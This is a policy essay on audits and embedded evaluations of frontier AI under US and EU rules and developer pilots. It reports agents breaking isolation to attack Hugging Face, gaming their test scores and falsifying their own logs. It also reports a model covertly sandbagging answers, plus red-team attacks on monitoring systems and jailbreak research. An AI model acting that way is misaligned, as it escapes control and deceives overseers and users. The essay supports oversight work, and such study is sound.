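An Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. A developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous and what it does when a model reaches them. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. A developer could therefore pass with a threshold that is far too high, as long as it followed its framework.

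The accord has a similar limitation, because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intended. This is worth knowing, given the recent escapes from test environments, but a regulator can't learn from it whether the controls were the right ones.

FRONTIER's IVOs would have to answer that harder question. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would need one. The IVO would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable" mitigation, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. There is no agreed way to calculate this. An IVO could measure a model's score on a virology test, but it would still have to decide how much medical research would justify a given chance of an epidemic.

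The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits if a disaster followed. An injured person could sue only over death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules could not be found to have committed such misconduct. There is a reasonable case for this protection, since few organisations could afford to vouch for a frontier model if they might have to pay for a catastrophe. But it would leave the threat of losing their licence as the main check on IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

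This gives an IVO a reason to record every concern it has. But developers would choose among competing IVOs, and might prefer one that raised fewer concerns. The bill's sponsors seem aware of this problem, since the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, report every year on competition among IVOs and their independence from the industry.

The Illinois and federal texts cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model that gives thousands of people bad medical advice falls outside the definition. Kalkar and colleagues consider this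 too narrow and want IVOs to assess particular uses, such as screening job applicants. Under the current definition, an assessor could meet every requirement without examining most of the questions that university researchers ask about AI.

### What assessors see and what others may read

SB 315 gives an auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. It doesn't mention staff interviews or model testing. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. An auditor could argue that it needs to query a model to find out whether a safeguard works, but it would have to make that argument to the developer that hired it.

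FRONTIER would give assessors more access. Both compliance auditors and IVOs would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. Any confidentiality or security conditions on an IVO would have to be narrowly tailored, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

The bill also does more to protect the report itself. In Illinois the auditor delivers its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow. The state gets the redacted copy too. The act gives the emergency management agency and the attorney general no express right to the full report, although its exemption of unredacted copies from freedom-of-information requests suggests that they might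 obtain one.

A federal IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't edit the report before the government read it. The public would again see a redacted version within 30 days. Federal and participating state officials could challenge excessive redactions, but researchers who suspected that a developer had redacted embarrassing findings could not. The Under Secretary would decide each challenge.

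In California, by contrast, a designated IVO reports annually on its standards, methods and relevant changes in its funding. That would help someone studying the assessors, but the IVO doesn't have to report what it found about any model. The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish anything.

### What American regulators can do with an assessment

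American regulators can't yet rely on any of these schemes for much. No developer has had to produce an audit under any of them. When Illinois audits begin, a bad result won't keep a model off the market, but it could help the attorney general show that a developer broke its own framework. The civil penalty for that is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer might not be fined at all for a late audit, because the act sets no deadline for finishing one.

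Under FRONTIER, an assessment could have much greater consequences. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model, including the developer's own use of it. Fines of up to $1 million per violation would accumulate daily. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. This resembles a back-check, a repeat measurement that tests whether the first assessor reported truthfully, although the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it.

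Much of this depends on the Under Secretary. Developers would have to hire an IVO only after the Under Secretary had licensed one with the capacity to take the work, and they would then have another year, so the duty would never begin if no licence were issued. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, worries that nobody could enforce the bill if the Under Secretary lost interest, though he says he hadn't read all of it. He overstates the point slightly, since state attorneys general could also sue if they opted in, but they would opt in under regulations written by the Under Secretary.

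States might not be able to fill the gap. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that the bill would stop them from passing new laws on third-party auditing of frontier developers. Under Illinois's SB 315, a developer can comply by following a federal regime instead, provided that the state considers the regime at least equivalent and that it includes independent audits.

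### Openings for outside researchers in American law

None of the American texts gives university researchers access to a frontier model. The most direct opportunity is in California, where the definition of an AI auditor includes academic institutions. A university could apply for designation as an IVO, but a developer would still have to choose to hire it. The state agency may also consult academics and civil-society groups about its criteria. Its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but they don't have to include academics or civil-society groups.

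Under FRONTIER, a university laboratory might subcontract for an IVO, for example by providing expertise in virology. It would then take on the IVO's confidentiality duties. Academics might also sit on the expert panels that advise on licences, although the bill doesn't reserve seats for them.

The Illinois act and the federal bill offer everyone some smaller benefits. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which the drafters intended to help people verify claims about models. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the government, so a researcher who discovers that a model has caused serious harm has an official place to send the evidence. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

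Researchers won't be able to study those reports in detail, because Illinois exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting by January 2029. Researchers won't be able to use that information for the kind of firm-by-firm check that SLCG made of FINRA.

SB 315's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation, so a developer can share an unreleased model with a university without triggering the disclosures that accompany a release. The act doesn't require developers to share models this way.

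### When the EU code requires outside evaluators

Developers' own policies leave external evaluation largely to their discretion. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic promises it "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The paper also quotes a firmer requirement in Appendix 3.5 of the EU code's safety chapter, under which signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

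The appendix has two exceptions. Under the first, a signatory needs no external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities, so a developer would struggle to use the exception for a new flagship. It is better suited to a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model.

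The other exception applies when a signatory has looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A search made in good faith could fail because there are so few competent evaluators, but a search could also fail because the developer offered terms that no good evaluator would accept.

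Signatories must therefore have their models with systemic risk evaluated externally by default, and can't skip this just because they consider their internal tests sufficient. The AI Act itself requires all providers of such models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but doesn't require the evaluators to be external. Meta refused to sign, and can try to satisfy the Commission by other means.

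Under the code, a qualified evaluator must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. A university group could meet these conditions, although the security requirement may be expensive. The signatory decides whom to appoint and must justify the choice in its model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must also include any available external evaluations, or explain which exception applied. This is the only one of the five schemes in which a regulator with power over the model already receives assessments by evaluators the developer chose.

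Signatories have also promised to give an adequate number of independent evaluators, whom they haven't hired, free access to their most capable released models, to the models' written reasoning where available, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to sue or retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find, which is a limited safe harbour. Developers set the criteria and select the applicants, and the exception for similarly safe models applies too. Still, no American text offers outsiders anything comparable.

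### The EU's scientific panel

Academics can also work for the regulator. Under the AI Act, the Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. Members must declare their interests publicly and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This independence requirement is stricter than the Illinois rule, which covers only an auditor's relationship with the developer that hired it.

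The panel's most important power is the qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the Act, it may send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. The alert gives the Commission grounds to demand information from the developer or investigate the model, but doesn't oblige it to act. If the panel needs documents for its own work, it can ask the Commission to request them, but can't demand them from a developer directly.

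Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents don't settle whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission, rather than the developer, chooses the assessor, and may appoint independent experts from the panel or elsewhere if they meet the same standard of independence. It can require the developer to provide access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine the developer for refusing.

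A professor on the panel could in principle raise a concern about a model and later help to test it. But most researchers will never be on the panel, and the Act gives them no formal way to make it consider their findings. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, but researchers as such do not. The Act also has no equivalent of researchers' right to request platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Researchers who join the panel or carry out an evaluation must keep what they learn from that work confidential, so they may be able to tell the Commission what is wrong with a model but not publish it.

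## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting evaluators work inside their offices, well before any American law will require an audit. Outside teams used to test models mainly through an online connection that the developer set up. In these embedded assessments, evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents. The arrangement is voluntary, so each evaluator has to negotiate its own terms, which can differ even within the same company.

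### Why evaluators want to be on site

Developers increasingly use their best models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. The risk depends on what a company allows a model to do and how closely it monitors the model. Charnock and colleagues argue in a September 2026 paper on embedded assessments that outsiders can't judge that risk well from a distance. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote testing, but an evaluator would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, and the real systems change constantly.

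An evaluator in the building can also follow up on surprises, for example by asking an engineer about a gap in a log and requesting the missing part. After an incident, the evaluator's contracts and computer accounts may already be in place. On-site work also has a security benefit for developers, because the evaluator can use a company laptop in a locked room, whereas remote testing requires sending access credentials over the internet.

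Developers worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets and take them to a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, company devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They cite an American rule that bars some senior bank examiners for a year from paid work at banks they have supervised. That rule mainly guards against examiners going easy on a future employer. Barring evaluators from joining competitors protects the developer's secrets, but preventing capture would also require barring them from joining the developer they assess.

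Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, with evaluators seeing whatever the company's own risk assessors see. The developer would have to explain any refusal of access. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and the developer could redact sensitive information but couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. The paper also mentions the option of an exit clause that could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before publication, which would undermine much of this by giving the developer an effective veto.

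### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when METR sent one researcher, David Rein, to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to these systems and made staff available to answer questions. He wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and some of his colleagues at METR received a redacted version.

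Rein found several new weaknesses, one of which he called "pretty severe". Anthropic has fixed some of them, including one within a day. Rein still expected the monitoring to catch some, but not all, attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks. METR concluded that nothing he found severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

Much of Rein's confidence depended on the models not knowing how the monitoring worked. In one test, he asked models to tell 16 good ideas for getting round Anthropic's controls from 16 bad ones. The best model scored 59%, not much better than guessing, while a human specialist scored about 90% on a sample of 12. This is a reason for secrecy, because a future model could learn from a full public account. The conclusion also may not hold for later models, which may know more or reason better.

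METR's first announcement gave almost no detail about the weaknesses. The *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, gave more. METR let each company approve the non-public information in the report, so Anthropic could have kept the weaknesses out, but it let METR describe them quite frankly. METR's account of the exercise doesn't mention payment, although its standard policy is to refuse money from developers for independent assessments.

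### Two reviews at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. They spent six days on site between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI's test would score them.

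OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Charnock and colleagues add that the evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The report therefore covers the agents in detail but includes very little about how well OpenAI responded to them.

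The evidence was hard to analyse. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, quotes Greenblatt in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) as saying that these agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. The team also found that the agents under investigation had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale.

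Working on site helped the team get better evidence with each visit. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the team back to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data, and again after the team pointed out that the data was incomplete. An evaluator with a fixed package of files might have noticed the same gaps but would have found it harder to fill them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The team could describe the terms of the engagement, and it stated on the cover that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those the report noted.

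METR and Redwood couldn't offer readers the same assurance about a second review, which they carried out at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them and their company-issued devices never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

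OpenAI received a 61-page report on the second review. The public got a broad summary in October, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Readers of the summary know only that OpenAI had the right to remove material. The first review of OpenAI, which involved the same two organisations that same summer, gave readers a rough idea of what was missing.

### Accenture's contract with Anthropic

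Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to bring in embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Six days later the company announced a partnership with Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty's staff will have access comparable to that of Anthropic employees, which should let them follow models through training and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. The two companies were still working out the details. Accenture may also assess other developers, and Anthropic may use other evaluators.

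According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It says the urgency of the work justifies this, but that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies may threaten its independence more than its fee does. A damaging report on Claude, Anthropic's model, could make it harder for Accenture to sell its own services. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". They said the evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developer, and that its pay shouldn't depend on its findings. Accenture would fail the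 first condition if its promotional work for Anthropic is significant.

Anthropic's own test is easier to pass. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it. Accenture has so many other clients that it could probably survive losing Anthropic. Its size also lets it place evaluators with several developers at once, which the nonprofits lack the capacity to do. But a firm that doesn't depend on a client can still have a conflict of interest, and the published criteria don't settle how Anthropic will deal with Accenture's.

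### METR's return to Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees desks, company hardware and access to internal tools, which are better terms than METR had in March. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes their access as broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. METR uses its own funding. The team can study training and safeguards as well as finished models, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

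Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because METR may also work with other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. The six evaluators also must not share their work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

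Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto a report. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories the two agreed in advance, and METR can complain publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. These terms come closer than any others so far to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, Anthropic has no legal obligation to keep METR.

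METR's first report from this period, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was less open than those terms suggest. It examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much wider right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, though the announced terms may apply only to later work. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

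Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would also help its competitors. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. A second opinion is most useful in such cases, and no one else can offer one without seeing the evidence. METR did at least list the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

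### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. Later that month the company published its expectations for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord.

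Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, including whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them and whether models have tried this during internal use. OpenAI will provide code, training data and intermediate versions of models. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has limited Apollo's access to particular models and periods. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

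One documented case would be enough for Apollo to show that a model had tried to subvert its controls, but these limits make it harder to show that no model had ever tried, because Apollo would need to know about all the models and periods that it can't examine. Researchers at the safety group Nightingale have similarly said that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

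Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request the redaction of confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it hears in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes whistleblowing by conversation nearly useless unless a written record exists.

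Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and temporary workspace.

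Transluce can use at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but can't publish any results about such models. OpenAI can also request redactions from the rest of the report. A full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee might learn of a serious problem in an internal model that the public never hears about. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee.

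METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

Goodfire, the fourth assessor, will study what happens inside models during training. It will publish some of its findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that Goodfire turned down an OpenAI acquisition offer worth more than $5 billion. That suggests Goodfire wants to stay independent as a company, but helping OpenAI debug its models is a different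 job from auditing them.

Critics have focused on how little the assessors can learn from staff. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal messages. She says conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved.

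OpenAI has a point about standards, and it gave this much access voluntarily. But Altman himself set the standard of employee-like access, and Transluce has confirmed that its own pilot falls short of it. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main thing an Illinois audit would check.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

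In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the METR report on Hugging Face. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

All three researchers have since criticised the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise that makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed to employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

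OpenAI may well have had legitimate grounds for the dismissals, since a company that handles dangerous models needs rules about what its employees share. The researchers also have personal reasons to think badly of the company. But even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could affect the assessments through the chilling effect that Mowshowitz warns of. An employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs over outside collaboration may say less to an assessor, particularly when OpenAI decides whom the assessor can meet.

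### Pressures on METR and SecureBio

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so doubts about its independence affect a large share of embedded assessment. The Straits Times reports that critics, including David Sacks, suspect METR is too close to people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR replies that it accepts no money from AI companies or the people who run them. It has also published unwelcome findings about both companies, which suggests that it doesn't simply work for the industry.

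Free computing is a weaker form of support than payment. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services for free during the Hugging Face investigation. METR can't pay salaries with these credits, and it used them to investigate OpenAI itself. But the credits do make it harder for METR to work without the developer's cooperation, since it would otherwise have to find $400,000 for a single short investigation.

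The clearest evidence of pressure comes from METR itself. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues say that METR relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They admit that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

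Few commercial auditors would publish such a candid disclosure. It also shows why refusing payment isn't enough. METR was partly concerned that the public would lose information if developers stopped inviting evaluators, and an evaluator with no financial motive could soften a sentence for the same reason. Readers can't tell which sentences changed, so they have to rely on METR's assurance that its conclusions stayed the same.

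Too little time can also weaken an assessment, even if no one interferes with its results. SecureBio disclosed that it had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra, so readers could discount its results, but the short access still limited its testing.

The early embedded assessments were also shorter than the 20 business days in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions. METR's first visit to Anthropic lasted about 15 business days and the monitoring review at OpenAI lasted 16, while the Hugging Face team had six days on site. Under newer arrangements, Transluce will have nearly 30 business days and Apollo around 80. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document its working conditions. If other evaluators do the same, a regulator could compare assessments and see which evaluators had enough time and access to support their conclusions.

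### What outside researchers can check or reuse

Embedded assessments give university researchers more material to read than to test. The Hugging Face report, the most detailed so far, describes how the team sorted more than 70,000 messages and files into categories. A university group could use similar methods on groups of agents that it runs itself, but it couldn't repeat the original analysis from the 30 quoted passages of reasoning in the public version. Even with the full transcripts, the group would need a large computing budget.

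Rein's test of attack ideas is also hard to reuse. METR has published the scores and an example of each kind of idea, but the test set was meant to help Anthropic improve its monitoring. Other researchers could build a similar test, though they would have to guess what makes an idea good or bad against systems they can't see. They can use METR's report on AI research at Anthropic mainly to learn which conclusions they have to take on trust.

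Transluce can publish results only about released models. This restriction makes its report less informative but may make it easier to check, because other researchers will be able to query the same models. A university group could run its own tests for deception and compare the results with Transluce's. The group would find a disagreement hard to explain without the raw reasoning or OpenAI's internal tests, but the disagreement would still give the AI Office or a state attorney general a reason to ask questions.

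The fullest reports remain with the companies. Some could eventually become public through the courts, although researchers can't plan studies around that possibility. Charnock and colleagues point out that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach, and California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident and others.

No university is among the assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI have named. Academics at Harvard and Stanford have helped design embedded assessments by co-writing the Charnock paper. To take part in an embedded assessment, a university would need an invitation from a developer and staff who could spend weeks in the developer's offices, and it would have to let the developer redact their work. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with several more organisations, but in October it named only one of them, Hugging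 Face.

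## University researchers who test released models

Once a model is on sale, university researchers can test it without an invitation. They can open an account on the day of release, choose their own questions and publish the results without showing the developer a draft. No evaluator working inside Anthropic or OpenAI has that much freedom. But university researchers see only what other customers see, and the developer can close their account.

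### What an ordinary account makes possible

Researchers usually write a set of prompts, send them to the model through its public interface and score the replies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites about 20 studies that found flaws in released models from the outside. One concerned languages with little text for models to learn from. In others, researchers removed models' safety measures without detection by using the developers' fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model further on their own data.

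These studies date from 2023 and early 2024, so developers may have fixed the particular flaws. The method is still sound, because a failure that others can reproduce proves that a flaw exists.

Anyone with an account can produce a striking demonstration, but measuring what a model can do takes more work. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, quote Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, who said he had used a Claude model weaker than Anthropic's best to "completely ransomware a machine". A regulator can't learn from his demonstration how often this works, how much depended on his own skill, or whether an older model would have done as well. A university group could find out by running the same task many times, on several models, with users of different ability. The group would need only ordinary accounts, provided the developers tolerated the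 experiment.

Researchers can study open-weight models more deeply than closed ones. They can download a model, read its internal states, retrain it and keep an unchanged copy, so that another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later. But a downloaded model comes without the filters and monitoring that OpenAI or Anthropic puts around its own products, so researchers can't use it to test those safeguards. Open-weight models also trail the leading closed ones by some months.

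### What a customer cannot see

When a closed model refuses a request, a customer often can't tell why. Longpre and colleagues explain that a separate filter may have caught the request, the model itself may have declined, or the website may have cut off the answer. A regulator would want to know which, because a filter that the developer can switch off is a different protection from a model that won't help. Developers also change and withdraw models, sometimes before anyone can repeat a test.

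Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a clear example of what can go wrong. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 as a version of its powerful Mythos model with safeguards for general use. If a user asked about dangerous areas of cybersecurity or biology, Fable openly passed the request to a weaker model. However, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable deliberately weakened its answers to requests about building frontier AI without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

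If a computer science laboratory had tested how well Fable could build the systems used to train large AI models, it would have received poor answers and might have reported that the model lacked the ability. A regulator who read that report would have underestimated the model. Only a tiny share of the public's traffic was affected, but nearly every question in the laboratory's study could have been.

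Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the limits visible. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, had called the hidden limits "appalling". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter, credits Anthropic with a quick change but adds that this doesn't fully restore trust. Outsiders got the policy reversed, but they knew about it only because Anthropic had written it down.

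In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find that most third-party assessments still rely on public products and information. They call such work valuable but insufficient, because public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a company's own tests or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Brundage promotes AI audits and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the Fable example supports it.

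### How terms of service deter testing

To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to. Developers' usage policies usually forbid such requests, whatever the purpose. A researcher who breaks the policy also breaks the terms of service, and the developer can close the account or sue. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) points out that company policies didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to American national security. Jailbreaking a model means getting round its safeguards, typically with an unusual prompt.

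Companies have closed researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues cite a case, documented by Marcus and Southen in 2024, in which good-faith researchers lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Reid Southen also co-wrote the safe-harbour paper, so it partly describes what had happened to one of its own authors.

Lawsuits are a more remote but real danger. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act have caused trouble for security researchers. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking. That research was for a lawsuit rather than a scientific study, but a university lawyer who read about the dispute might well advise a professor against testing released models.

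Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy was also written for security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, so it fits poorly with a study of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to some groups of people.

The effect on research is hard to measure because there is no published record of the studies researchers decided not to do. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who choose milder attacks, wait to see what happens to others, or share their findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they are good evidence that researchers are worried, but they don't show how much work that worry has prevented.

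### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors, most of them from universities, asked AI companies to protect people who do good-faith research and follow company rules for reporting flaws. Companies would promise not to sue them for the research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend or restrict their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the announcement and the co-authors' argument that such research matters most for closed models with millions of users.

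The legal and technical safe harbours solve different problems. A doctoral student might send a chatbot 500 requests for help with malicious software to find out how many it refuses. If the company's automatic monitoring closes her account after 40 requests, the legal safe harbour protects her from a lawsuit, but she still can't finish the study. With a technical safe harbour as well, the company would leave the account open or restore it when she appealed.

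Criminals could pretend to be researchers, so the company needs a way to tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities or nonprofits could authorise accounts in advance. Alternatively, companies could explain each suspension and hear appeals. The first method is safer, but it favours people who belong to an institution. Southen, for example, appears on the paper without an affiliation, so he would probably have needed the second method.

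Klyman and colleagues stress that under either promise, researchers would still have to obey the law, take reasonable steps to disclose flaws responsibly and, if challenged, justify their actions afterwards. The case for checking people in advance has become stronger since 2024, because a company that wrongly trusts someone with a model able to break into well-defended software risks far more than one that wrongly trusted someone with GPT-4.

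A safe harbour would protect a researcher who asks a forbidden question, but some problems with black-box testing would remain. The company still wouldn't have to provide a version of the model without safeguards or reveal why the model refused.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

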